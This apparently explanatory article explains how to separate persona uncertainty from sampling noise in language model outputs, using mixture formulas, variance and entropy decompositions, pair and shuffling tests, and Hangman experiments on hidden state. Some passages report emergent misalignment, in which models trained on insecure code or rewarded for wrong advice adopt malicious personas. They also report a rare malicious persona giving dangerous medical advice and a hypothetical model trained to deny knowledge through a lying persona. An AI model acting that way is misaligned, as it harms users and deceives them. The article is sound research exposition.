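# Persona uncertainty and sampling noise in language model output

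## Why do a language model's continuations differ from one sample to the next?

A language model is a neural network that calculates what text is likely to follow a given passage. When it is run several times on the same prompt, it usually generates several different continuations, theText that follows the prompt. There are two main explanations. One is that the persona changes between runs, which is researchers' word for a character or author with stable traits who gives a text its voice. Models learn from text by many people, and a prompt often leaves open what sort of person is writing, so each run may continue in a different person's voice. The other explanation is that the voice stays the same and only the words vary by chance. The settings of the software that picks the words can also add or remove variety. The question is how much of the variation comes from a change of persona.

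Take this prompt:

> My neighbour asked me again this morning whether the well water is safe to drink. I told her

Here are three continuations, invented for illustration:

1. to wait for the lab results, which should come on Thursday.
2. it was fine, and that the county sends those letters to everybody.
3. I've drunk it since 1961 and she could judge the effects for herself.

The three answers alone don't show why they differ. They could come from a cautious person, one who distrusts officials, and an old man with a dry sense of humour. They could also all come from one person, because the neighbour is asking "again", and someone who hears the same question every morning will be patient on some days and not on others. Or the third answer may have a very low probability under the model, and have turned up only because someone had set the software to favour unlikely words.

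### How a model produces text

Models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, the model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), gives the example "So long and thanks for", where the model assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". A program then picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Each complete run of this loop produces one sample.

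The model therefore picks every token partly by chance, and each pick changes the probabilities for all the later ones. One early word can make two runs very different. If the word after "I told her" is "to", advice will follow, but if it is "it", a judgment about the water is more likely.

The software can adjust the model's probabilities before picking a token. Temperature is a setting that sharpens each next-token distribution (below 1) or flattens it (above 1). The software raises every probability to the power of one over the temperature, then rescales them to add up to 1. At temperature 0.5, "all" in the textbook example rises from 0.44 to 0.58 and "that" falls from 0.08 to 0.02. At temperature 2, "all" falls to 0.35 and "that" rises to 0.15. Truncation discards the low-probability tokens before picking. Top-k truncation keeps the k most probable tokens, so with k = 2 only "all" and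 "the" remain. Top-p, or nucleus, truncation keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to at least p. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, without any randomness.

The slides of the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* lecture compare three decoding methods on the prompt "The city of Paris is". Greedy decoding gives "the capital of France", nucleus sampling gives a remark about architecture, and sampling from the full distribution gives "accordion Tuesday gravel". The last example is exaggerated, but no one would attribute that continuation to a persona.

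At temperature 0, decoding is greedy, so every run should produce the same output. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial services still return varying answers at that setting. The largest cause, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), is that a server processes each request in a batch with other users' requests. The batch size changes the order in which the chips add numbers, and because the numbers are rounded, a different order can give a slightly different total. This variation has nothing to do with personas, but it can be mistaken for a property of the model.

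Developers build language models in two stages, which *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains for a general reader. Pre-training produces a base model by teaching a network to predict the next piece of text in books, news articles, code and forum threads. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant model by adjusting it on dialogues between a user and an assistant until the assistant's replies are helpful and accurate. A base model that receives a question may answer it or may continue with four more questions, as if copying out an exam paper, whereas an assistant model will nearly always answer. Both generate text in the same way, one token at a time.

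### The mixture formula

The persona explanation has a short mathematical form:

$$p(\text{text} \mid \text{context}) = \sum_{\text{personas}} p(\text{text} \mid \text{persona}, \text{context}) \times p(\text{persona} \mid \text{context})$$

The probability that the model produces a particular continuation after a particular context depends on two factors for each possible speaker, or persona. The first, p(persona | context), is the probability of that speaker given the text so far, and these probabilities together form the posterior over personas. The second, p(text | persona, context), is the probability that the speaker would continue the context in exactly that way. Multiplying the two factors for each speaker and adding the products gives the probability of the continuation. The model's output distribution is therefore a mixture, which is an average of the speakers' distributions weighted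 by how probable each speaker is.

Suppose the well prompt has only two possible speakers, a cautious one with probability 0.7 and a stubborn one with probability 0.3. The cautious speaker tells the neighbour to wait for the lab results 80% of the time, and the stubborn one does so 10% of the time. The model then gives that answer with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59. But a single speaker who recommends waiting 59% of the time would produce the same figure. Counting how often that answer appears, even in a thousand samples, can't show whether there are two possible speakers or one.

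Between-persona variation arises because different samples come from different personas, here the cautious and the stubborn neighbour. Within-persona variation would remain even if the persona were known and fixed. For example, even the stubborn neighbour recommends the lab results one time in ten. A decoding artifact is a change in the output distribution caused by the sampling settings rather than the model's own probabilities. It is not in the formula because temperature and truncation act on the probabilities after the model has produced them.

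Experimenters can measure the first two directly when they supply the personas. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), each model answered 30 items of a moral questionnaire under each of 100 fixed personas, ten times per item. One score summarizes how much the average answers differ between personas, and another summarizes how much a single persona's answers to the same item vary across repetitions. With an open prompt like the one about the well, the continuations have no persona labels, so any split into personas is an inference.

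### From simulators to persona selection

The mixture reading is popular largely because of "Simulators", an essay by the pseudonymous writer Janus. Earlier theorists had sorted imagined AI systems into agents that pursue goals, genies that follow orders and oracles that answer questions. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, Janus argued in September 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, that models like GPT are none of these. Janus called the model a simulator and the characters in its text "simulacra", comparing the model to the laws of physics and the characters to the things that move according to those laws. The same model can simulate characters with opposite aims, so two runs from one prompt can contain different characters without any change in the model.

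Three months later, *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) reported a small experiment in which the mix of authors behind the training text was known. The text was an imaginary encyclopedia written by three types of author in equal numbers. A-type authors believed one set of propositions, B-type authors believed another, and O-type authors believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article listed ten propositions that its author believed. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles, without labels showing who wrote them, and then sampled new ones. Of the new articles, 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% fitted a B-type author and 36% fitted only an O-type author, close to the equal shares in the training data. The samples contradicted each other, but each one read like the work of a single author.

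Andreas also found that a linear readout of the network's internal state at the fifth token identified the author type with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the initial state to the average for A-type articles, the network generated A-type propositions 89% of the time. In this toy world, then, between-persona variation is real and can be located in the network's internal state. There is also within-persona variation, since two A-type articles list different facts. Andreas notes that the network does not begin committed to any set of beliefs. Information about the speaker enters gradually, as the program picks each token.

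In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) applied the idea to chatbots, focusing on the base model. They wrote that a dialogue agent "does not commit to playing a single, well defined role in advance". Instead, it maintains what they call, after Janus, a superposition of simulacra. "Superposition" comes from quantum physics, but here it means only a probability distribution over all the characters that fit the conversation so far, which narrows as the conversation goes on. They compare the agent to a performer in improvised theatre rather than an actor with a script, and offer a game of twenty questions as a way to test this account.

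In February 2026, Marks and colleagues described how post-training changes the distribution, crediting Janus, Andreas, and Shanahan and colleagues, among others, for the underlying idea. According to their persona selection model, pre-training teaches a network a distribution over personas, including many rival hypotheses about what "the Assistant" in a dialogue is like, such as helpful, rude or manipulative. Each post-training example then works as evidence, shifting weight toward the hypotheses that predicted the Assistant's reply. This would explain why a model that learns to write insecure code can start to express a wish to harm people, because someone who slips security holes into code is more likely to be malicious or subversive in general.

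Post-training still leaves a distribution, now over versions of the Assistant. Chance at runtime and the content of the conversation both affect which version a sample shows. Marks and colleagues state that they do not consider the Assistant a single coherent persona across contexts. Anthropic, which published the work, is confident that persona selection is an important part of how current assistants behave, but less confident about how completely it explains that behavior.

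Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) call base models "persona mixture models" in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*. They argue that a context usually says little about its speaker, so the distribution over speakers is broad, and so is the output. They don't count it as an error when two runs from the same short description produce people with incompatible traits, because the description fits both people. Their hidden variable is broader than a persona, though, since it includes a speaker's momentary emotions, beliefs and goals as well as lasting character. The same neighbour in a patient and an irritable mood therefore counts as two states. This definition reclassifies some variation within a persona as variation between personas, so any figure for the split depends on how its author defines the hidden variable.

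Kang and colleagues differ from Marks and colleagues on assistant models, at least in emphasis. Kang and colleagues hold that post-training aims at one consistent voice and makes the personality largely independent of the context, so that the model can no longer be described simply as a mixture of human speakers. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) takes a position between the two, in which the model averages over characters very unevenly and a default Assistant stands out in both the model's internal representations and its behaviour.

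### Variety without a speaker

The formula is weaker evidence of a speaker than it can seem, because any probability distribution can be broken up this way, over any hidden variable. For example, the equation would still hold if one summed over the weather on the day of writing. A model's output can therefore fit the formula perfectly even if nothing in the network corresponds to a speaker. A network trained on varied text will give varied output simply because it has learned which words tend to follow which, and how often.

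Some of the variation between samples has nothing to do with who is speaking. Marks and colleagues gave a base model texts in which someone flips a coin, and ended each text before the result. The model typically assigned a probability of around 50% to each side. This uncertainty is about the coin, regardless of who is telling the story.

Researchers who use the mixture vocabulary often avoid claiming that it describes a model's internal mechanism. Shanahan and colleagues decline to say whether simulacra are explicitly represented inside a dialogue agent, in superposition or otherwise, and use the term to describe behaviour. In *R²A*, Zhang, You and colleagues (2026) write a model's output as "persona selection" multiplied by "persona realization", which is the mixture formula with a continuous hidden state. They add that this decomposition is functional and doesn't require the network to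 carry out the two steps in separate modules.

The toy encyclopedia counts against the rival reading, since Andreas found the author type inside the network and could change the output by changing it. But the author type was almost the only hidden structure in that data. Real models are messier, as Andreas concedes with an example from a version of GPT-3. The narrator says she never ate grilled cheese before her mother died, then recalls that her mother always made it for her as a child. No author with coherent beliefs would write that. Andreas generated the text with greedy decoding, so sampling noise can't explain the contradiction.

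A different objection applies to assistant models. The philosopher David Chalmers has argued that Claude, Anthropic's assistant, "realizes" the Assistant, where others would say that it role-plays it. Lindsey replied by asking what the model is doing when it writes John F. Kennedy's lines in a transcript. *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* answers that the two cases differ because a model that plays the Assistant meets users, files and code interpreters that behave as an AI system would expect, while a model that plays Kennedy soon runs into evidence that it is not Kennedy. If that is right, experience should narrow the distribution over Assistants and leave it wide only for traits that nothing in the model's environment tests.

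### What a rare bad answer means

Suppose an assistant model gives dangerous medical advice once in a thousand samples. The cause may be an unlucky token early in the answer, which shaped the rest. In that case a second sample will most likely be fine, and a lower temperature or some truncation of the sampling distribution may remove most of the problem. Or the model may assign a probability of 0.001 to a malicious persona who gives such advice every time. That persona would also behave badly on other subjects, and the rate of one in a thousand holds only for that prompt. If the next user writes something a hundred times more likely to occur in the malicious persona's conversations than in the ordinary Assistant's, the malicious persona's probability rises to about 9%.

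Research on how models fail doesn't usually separate persona uncertainty from sampling noise. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) generally took at least 30 samples per question and divided the error into bias, the tendency to fail in the same way each time, and variance, the tendency to fail differently from one sample to the next. Variance made up a larger share of the error when the models reasoned for longer, and resampling often fixed the failures. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But they don't split the variance by persona. A model that adopts a coherent, ill-intentioned persona in three runs out of thirty would also score high on variance, though it would be misleading to call those three runs accidents.

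The text sometimes hints at whether another persona produced a wrong answer. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it worked out that this was correct, answered "No", and corrected itself in the next sentence. They suspect that the model was clumsily combining two traits of the Assistant: a habit of saying no to simple yes-or-no sums and a good knowledge of arithmetic. A second character who can't add is a far less natural explanation. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports the reverse case. Versions of OpenAI's o3-mini that were rewarded for incorrect advice sometimes named another persona in their written reasoning, such as "AntiGPT" or a "bad boy", and did so on substantially more prompts than models rewarded for correct advice. A name in the reasoning doesn't prove that the persona produced the answer, but it is a much better reason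 to suspect one than a wrong answer alone.

Marks and colleagues also describe a hypothetical model that can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If training rewards the model for denying any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics, it might learn to simulate a version of Alice who lies, or it might learn to switch to Bob, whose denial is sincere, whenever the Olympics come up. The user gets the same false impression either way, but a test for a dishonest character would find one only in the lying Alice.

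## How can persona uncertainty be told apart from randomness in principle?

A change of persona affects every answer in a run, whereas chance acts on each answer separately. Two answers from the same run should therefore agree more often than two from different runs if the persona varies between runs, but not if a single persona's answers vary by chance. This test is statistically simple but hard to interpret, because a language model's answers can also agree for reasons unrelated to the persona.

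Suppose a prompt opens an interview with a villager about the well, and the model writes the villager's yes-or-no answers to questions such as "Do you trust the county's tests?" and "Would you give the water to a guest?" The villager is equally likely to be either of two personas. Persona A trusts the county and says yes to each question with probability 0.9, while persona B doesn't trust it and says yes with probability 0.1. The alternative is that there is only one possible villager, who is undecided and says yes to each question with probability 0.5.

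### Splitting the variation into two parts

Write Y for an answer, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no, and Z for the persona who gives it. The law of total variance, a standard result in probability theory, divides the variance of the answers like this:

$$\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z]\big)}_{\text{between personas}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid Z)\big]}_{\text{within personas}}$$

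Var is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. 𝔼 is an average, and the vertical bar means "given". So 𝔼[Y | Z] is one persona's average answer, 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, and the between-persona term measures how far apart those averages are. Var(Y | Z) is the variance of one persona's answers. The within-persona term averages this variance over the personas, weighted by their probabilities.

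In the example, the overall mean is 0.5. A's average is 0.4 above it and B's is 0.4 below, so the between-persona variance is 0.4² = 0.16. A yes-or-no answer with probability p of yes has variance p(1 − p), so the within-persona variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for both A and B. The total variance is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25. The rival villager's answers also have variance 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, but all of it is within one persona.

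The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the between-persona variance divided by the total variance, here 0.16 / 0.25 = 0.64. It is 0 for the rival, and it would be 1 if each persona always repeated its own answer and the two personas' answers differed. *The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the ICC to self-introductions that models wrote three times for each persona, and reports values between 0.17 and 0.51 for seven features of the language.

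An ICC describes a specific set of personas and their probabilities, not the model in general. If A said yes 60% of the time and B 40%, the ICC would drop to 0.04. If A and B kept their original rates of saying yes but B had a probability of only 1%, the between-persona variance would shrink to 0.006 and the ICC to 0.07, although B would differ from A as much as before. A low ICC is therefore weak evidence against a rare, very different persona.

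Entropy gives a second way to make the split, and it also works for answers that have no numerical value, such as a choice among five names:

$$H(Y) = H(Y \mid Z) + I(Y; Z)$$

H(Y) is the entropy of the answers, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible answer. It measures uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin has exactly 1 bit. H(Y | Z) is the average entropy within a persona. I(Y; Z) is the mutual information between persona and answer, which is how much the entropy falls on average once the persona is known. The mixture and the rival both have a total entropy of 1 bit. In the mixture, 0.47 bits of that is entropy within a persona and 0.53 bits is mutual information, while in the rival all of it is within the persona.

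The between-persona share is therefore 64% by variance and 53% by entropy, so a percentage means little unless the measure is stated. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) give both formulas for language models in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, with the model's parameters as the hidden variable. They call the two parts "epistemic" and "aleatoric". They also note that the entropy version has drawn criticism and that other researchers have proposed using the variance version instead.

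### Why one answer per continuation is never enough

The rate of yes answers can't separate the two models, since both answer yes in 50% of runs, however many runs the experimenter makes. The variance doesn't help either, because for a yes-or-no answer it depends only on that rate.

Other fields have the same problem. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that gives a coin a 50% chance of heads. The program may have learned that the coin is fair, or it may be unable to tell apart two coins with opposite biases. In economics, *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes* (de Paula and Tamer, 2026) compares a theory in which each person's choice is fixed in advance with one in which each person has only a probability of choosing. Both theories predict the same observable averages when each person chooses once, but they predict different results when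 the same people choose repeatedly.

Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, give the example of a model that looks at a group of X-rays of broken bones and predicts a 50% chance that each patient needs a cast. Either every scan is ambiguous, or half clearly show that a cast is needed and half clearly show that it isn't, but the model can't tell which are which. If one doctor reviews each scan, the opinions split 50–50 in both cases. If two doctors review each scan independently, they disagree half the time when the scans are ambiguous and never when the scans are clear.

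### What a second answer adds

Persona uncertainty can be told apart from randomness by getting two answers to the same question within one continuation. Suppose a model is equally likely to adopt persona A, which says yes 90% of the time, or persona B, which says yes 10% of the time. Either persona's two answers agree 82% of the time. If the model instead has a single persona that says yes half the time, the two answers agree 50% of the time. In twenty continuations, we would expect about 16 agreeing pairs with two personas and 10 with one. Both answers must come from the same continuation, because answers from separate runs agree 50% of the time in either case.

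Pairs of answers also give the between-persona variance. Both answers are yes in 41% of continuations, compared with 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% if the answers were independent. The difference, 0.16, is the covariance of the pair, which equals the between-persona variance. Johnson and colleagues prove a general version of this for any model that predicts pairs of independent responses accurately. They also show that no sampling is needed if the experimenter can read the model's probabilities. The variance is then the probability of a yes times the amount that a first yes raises the probability of a second, which here is 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16. The sampling settings must not change those probabilities, since at temperature 0.5 the chance of a second yes would rise from 82% to 95% without any change in the personas.

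Pairs of answers don't fully identify the personas. Suppose the continuation comes from a villager who says yes 82% of the time, with probability 0.61, or from one who never says yes, with probability 0.39. Pairs from these two have the same distribution as pairs from A and B, and the variance splits into the same 0.16 and 0.09. But the average entropy within a persona is 0.41 bits instead of 0.47, so pairs determine the variance split but not the entropy split. A third answer distinguishes the two cases, because A and B give three yeses in 36.5% of continuations and the other villagers do so in 33.6%. Vandermeulen and Scott (2015), in *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples*, prove the general rule that 2m − 1 observations from each group are enough to identify any mixture of m components, but 2m − 2 are not enough for some mixtures. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement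 Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies the same rule to repeated judgments by a language model, and finds that two hidden states require at least three judgments. By this rule, ten personas would require nineteen answers per continuation.

### What more context does to the split

A is nine times as likely as B to say yes, so each yes in the interview multiplies the odds that the speaker is A by nine. The table shows the split for the next answer.

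| Answers so far | Probability of A | Probability that the next answer is yes | Between personas | Within personas | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| Yes | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.058 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| Yes, yes | 0.988 | 0.89 | 0.008 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Yes, yes, yes | 0.9986 | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

After three yeses, the between-persona part is almost zero because the speaker is almost certainly A. The within-persona part stays at 0.09 however long the interview runs, since even a villager who trusts the county answers "no" one time in ten. The between-persona part falls on average, but it can rise after an unexpected answer. If the first answer is "yes" and the second is "no", the odds return to even and the between-persona part returns to 0.16.

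As a second test, an experimenter can stop a continuation after three yeses and resample the fourth answer many times. About 90% of the new answers will be yes if the two-persona account is right, but still 50% if there is only the undecided villager.

### Models copy themselves

Both tests assume that the answers are independent once the persona is fixed. This is reasonable for two doctors who never see each other's notes, but not for a language model, which generates its second answer with the first in its context. What people say also depends on what they have already said. Someone who has just said that she trusts the county will hesitate to say the opposite two lines later, and the training text contains many examples of this.

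This objection is serious because simple copying can reproduce the example exactly. Pilsung Kang (2026) analyses a speaker who repeats the last answer with some fixed probability and otherwise answers afresh, in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*. If the undecided villager repeats the last answer with probability 0.64, the two answers agree with probability 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.82. The full table of pairs is then the same as for A and B, so an experimenter would report an ICC of 0.64 even though there is only one persona.

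*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) reports a case of strong agreement without a prior hidden choice. The experimenters told models to secretly choose one of ten options. When they later asked for the choice, the answers were spread over all ten, so no choice had existed in that run. Once a model had written a choice, its later preference matched it in about 99% of branches. Someone who saw only the later text might easily conclude that the model had preferred that option all along.

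Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, measured how strongly a model's own answer affects its next one. The experiment covered 22 models with public weights and used six yes-or-no questions about each of 120 subjects, such as chess. Armstrong wrote a yes or a no into the model's first turn and recorded the change in its answer to a different question about the same subject. On average, changing the first answer moved the probability of a yes to the second question by 0.06 to 0.22 in 21 of the models, and by 0.71 in one very small model. In the villager example, it moves by 0.64, from 0.18 after a no to 0.82 after a yes. This comparison favors the models, because they already gave one answer a probability of at least 99% on most of the second questions, which left little room for movement.

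Not all of this effect is copying. The main prompt asked the model to answer as a randomly selected adult in an opinion survey, so the first answer is evidence about which adult is speaking, and a persona account would also predict some change in the second answer. Still, two of Armstrong's findings fit that account badly. First, removing a single direction from each model's internal activity, the same direction for every topic, left at most 17% of the effect. If the model were inferring what sort of person was speaking, one would expect answers about food and politicians to reveal different things about that person, although someone who tends to say yes to everything would also produce a shared direction. Second, the effect was often reversed. In one version of Qwen3-4B, a first yes made a second yes more likely for only 12% of question pairs under the survey prompt, compared with 81% under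 an assistant prompt.

A correlation between two answers can't by itself establish a change of speaker. Economists face a similar problem when they study people, and distinguish heterogeneity (people differ to begin with) from state dependence (an earlier choice changes a later one). The problem is harder with a language model because inferring a persona and copying an earlier answer both depend on the same text. We can separate the two only by examining which answers go together, and under what conditions.

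### Controls for copying

The cheapest control is to shuffle the questions. If a persona is the only link between the answers, their order doesn't matter. If the model repeats its last answer, it does, as the possible sequences of three answers show (sequences that begin with a no mirror these):

| Three answers in order | Personas A and B | One villager who repeats the last answer |
|---|---|---|
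| Yes, yes, yes | 36.5% | 33.6% |
| Yes, yes, no | 4.5% | 7.4% |
| Yes, no, yes | 4.5% | 1.6% |
| Yes, no, no | 4.5% | 7.4% |

The distance between answers has an even larger effect. The first and tenth answers still agree 82% of the time if the speaker is A or B, but only 51% of the time if the villager sometimes repeats the previous answer. Asking questions with different overall rates of yes also helps distinguish the two accounts. Suppose 70% of villagers would drink the water and 40% trust the tests. Under the persona account, trust in the tests stays at 40% regardless of question order. With a repetition probability of 0.64, it rises to 59% when the question about drinking comes first. Swapping two questions and counting disagreements can't distinguish the accounts, because this kind of repetition gives the same number of disagreements in both orders, as Kang proves.

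Some models have failed such checks. *CAPE* (2025) gave personality questionnaires to four models with the questions in random order, grouped by trait, or rotating through the traits. Two GPT models kept stable profiles, but Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B shifted strongly, especially when questions were grouped by trait, which gives a model the most to copy. Such a failure doesn't refute the persona account outright. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) reports that pretrained models don't in general meet the exact requirements of order-free inference, and treats averaging over several orders as a remedy. An experimenter can likewise average over several orders of the villager's questions and measure the covariance that remains.

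Passing the shuffling test is weaker evidence of persona uncertainty than it seems. The villager could answer by drawing from an urn that starts with one ball marked yes and one marked no, returning each ball along with another of the same kind. Early yeses would make later yeses more likely, yet every order of the same answers would have the same probability. De Finetti's theorem implies that these answers have the same distribution as answers from a mixture of speakers with different rates of yes, although there is only an urn. A model that chose each answer from the running tally of its earlier ones, as the urn does, would therefore pass every shuffling test.

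Another check of this kind is whether the probability of a yes stays the same on average after each answer. In the example, it moves from 0.5 to 0.82 after a yes and to 0.18 after a no, which average to 0.5. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) explains that when a model's predictions have this martingale property, a hidden variable exists that accounts for them. It also reports that Falck and colleagues found violations in language models on several synthetic tasks. The urn passes this check too, so the existence of a hidden variable is a mathematical result and doesn't show that the model contains one.

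A better control against tally-copying is to compare traits that are connected only through the speaker. Persona A might call the midday meal "lunch" and persona B "dinner". Copying a yes about the county's tests can't produce the word "lunch", and a speaker can stay consistent about water without using it. If the yes and "lunch" still occur together across continuations, the most likely reason is that the model has learned what sort of person says both. Rewording a question so that A would answer no is a weaker check, because Armstrong found many pairs in which a first yes made a second yes less likely. A model with that tendency could produce the persona pattern on reworded questions.

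The experimenter can also stop the answers from influencing each other. The model writes an opening in which the villager talks without answering any question, and the experimenter makes two copies and puts one question to each. If the answers still correlate across many openings, something in the shared opening must link them. This is close to the two-doctor design. It detects only what the opening has already revealed. If the copies branch off at the bare prompt, each may continue with a different villager, and the answers will be uncorrelated even when the two-persona account is true. Moving a question to its own context can also change the answer. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) compared asking models for several ratings at once with asking for each rating separately, and found differences on many criteria, mostly small to moderate.

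### A baseline from one fixed persona

The remaining control measures copying directly. The experimenter replaces the open prompt with a detailed description of persona A, which leaves little doubt about the speaker, and asks the same questions. If personas were the only link, the answers would now be independent of each other. Covariance is a better test of this than the raw rate of agreement, because A says yes 90% of the time, so its answers agree 82% of the time even without copying. The covariance is 0.81 − 0.9² = 0 for independent answers, and about 0.06 if A also repeats the last answer with probability 0.64. Any correlation that remains under the fixed persona is an estimate of copying, and only the excess under the open prompt is evidence of different speakers.

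A written persona can keep a model's answers fairly consistent. In *Stable Personas* (2026), differences between separate conversations under identical conditions made up only about 7% of the variance in questionnaire scores. But the baseline has two weaknesses. First, changing the prompt may change the copying itself, as it did in Armstrong's Qwen model, so the fixed-persona prompt should differ from the open one as little as possible. Second, if the description makes every answer nearly certain, there is no variation to correlate. In Kang's pilot with the same Qwen model, answers were nearly deterministic for 17 of 18 question pairs when the model answered directly and for 7 of 8 when it answered as a survey respondent. An ICC computed from such answers is a ratio of two numbers close to zero. It makes sense to check first that the answers vary at all, and to choose questions on which persona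 A's answers vary.

### How finely to divide the personas

Even in a perfect experiment, the split depends on what counts as a persona, as with the neighbour's patient and irritable moods. Suppose that A always says yes in one mood and says yes 80% of the time in another, while B never says yes in one mood and says yes 20% of the time in another. All four moods are equally likely. Counting each mood as a separate persona raises the between-persona part from 0.16 to 0.17 and the ICC from 0.64 to 0.68, although the answers stay the same. Treating A and B as a single persona, "a villager", lowers the ICC to 0. Dividing personas more finely either raises the between-persona part or leaves it unchanged, and once they are divided so finely that each persona's answer is certain, the ICC is 1.

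Survey data show how much can depend on this choice. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) analyzed answers to 15 attitude questions from 14,000 people in the European Social Survey. A profile of each person's observed attributes accounted for only about 19% of the variance in their answers. The other 81% is within-persona variation if a persona is a profile, but much of it becomes between-persona variation if a persona is an individual. The within-persona variation that remains then comes only from passing moods and slips of attention.

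The pair test partly settles this in practice, because it detects whatever lasts from one answer to the next. A mood therefore counts as a persona if it lasts the whole interview and as chance if it changes with every question. An experimenter interested in character rather than mood can lengthen the gap between the answers, for instance by having the model write the villager's diary and comparing entries from March and October.

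## Does the model settle on one persona as it writes?

A villager who gives ten answers in character may have been persona A from the first word, or may have become A while answering. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate the difference with the game of twenty questions. A person asks a chatbot to think of an object without naming it, asks yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks what the object was. The chatbot says it was a teapot, which fits all its answers. If the person regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits the earlier answers. A player who had picked a teapot at the start would say "teapot" again, so the chatbot had not picked the teapot at the start.

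Shanahan and colleagues compare the secret object in a game of twenty questions to the chatbot's role, which they describe as a superposition of characters. They report no counts for the game, but later experimenters have played many versions of it.

### Why a private choice doesn't last

A network given the same text twice calculates the same probabilities, apart from the small rounding differences described earlier. The only random step is the program's choice of a token, and the only record of that choice is the token itself. If the model "decides" on a teapot without writing it, nothing carries that decision to the next turn.

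*Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) examines where a chat system could store a secret number. The network's weights are the same for all users and don't change during a conversation. The cache saves the system from reprocessing earlier text, but it is computed entirely from that text and so adds no information. Long-term memory features store facts about the user. That leaves the hidden reasoning that many models write before they reply, which could hold the number. Many services delete this reasoning after each turn, but some newer ones keep it, so a choice written there can last without the user seeing it.

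### Hangman with a copied conversation

In January 2026, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, turned this into a theorem and an experiment. They define a public-only chat agent as one whose reply depends only on the visible conversation:

$$y_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Here H is the conversation up to the previous turn, x is the user's new message, y is the reply, and π gives the probability of each possible reply. A Hangman host should meet two conditions. Every reply should match one fixed secret word, and until the rules of the game single out that word, the conversation should fit at least one other word too. The theorem states that no public-only agent can guarantee both, and the proof is short:

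1. Suppose the conversation so far fits both "planet" and "puzzle".
2. The player guesses the letter "a". A host whose word is "planet" must show the "a", and a host whose word is "puzzle" must say that there isn't one.
3. The agent has the same conversation and the same guess in both cases, so its probabilities for the reply are the same.
4. One set of probabilities can't make "yes" certain and "no" certain. The agent will therefore sometimes be wrong for at least one of the two words.

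The proof assumes that either word could have been the secret behind the same conversation. It doesn't cover a host that uses "planet" in every game, which would need no memory and still leave the player unable to work out the word from the transcript. Such a host is plausible, because GPT-OSS 120B, one of the models in the experiment, revealed "planet" so often that Baldelli and colleagues call it the most severe collapse in their tests. But a word that is the same in every run can't explain why runs differ. The theorem does rule out a secret that varies between runs while the text stays the same, which is the kind of hidden choice that matters for personas.

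Baldelli and colleagues had four models with public weights host Hangman and a diagnosis game, in which the model keeps a medical condition secret and answers questions about symptoms. After four turns, they made six copies of the conversation. In one copy, they asked the model to reveal its secret. In each of the other five, they asked whether the secret was a particular word or condition. These five candidates included the revealed secret, and all were meant to fit the conversation. The model passed if it said yes to the revealed secret and no to the other four. Each figure in the table comes from 50 games.

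| Game and model | Visible conversation only | All private reasoning kept | Short private notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hangman, GPT-OSS 20B | 2% | 94% | 76% |
| Hangman, GPT-OSS 120B | 12% | 82% | 98% |
| Hangman, Qwen3 32B | 4% | 94% | 92% |
| Hangman, Qwen3 235B | 12% | 98% | 100% |
| Diagnosis, GPT-OSS 20B | 2% | 66% | 70% |
| Diagnosis, GPT-OSS 120B | 26% | 54% | 96% |
| Diagnosis, Qwen3 32B | 12% | 16% | 18% |
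| Diagnosis, Qwen3 235B | 14% | 82% | 56% |

The notes are a short text that the model rewrites after each turn and the user never sees. Four existing memory systems, which store and retrieve what was said in the conversation, mostly helped little. None got above 14% on Hangman, though one reached 50% on diagnosis with GPT-OSS 120B. It made little difference whether the experimenters copied the conversation after two, four, six or eight turns. With GPT-OSS 120B on Hangman, the pass rate stayed at 8–18% without private memory and 96–98% with notes.

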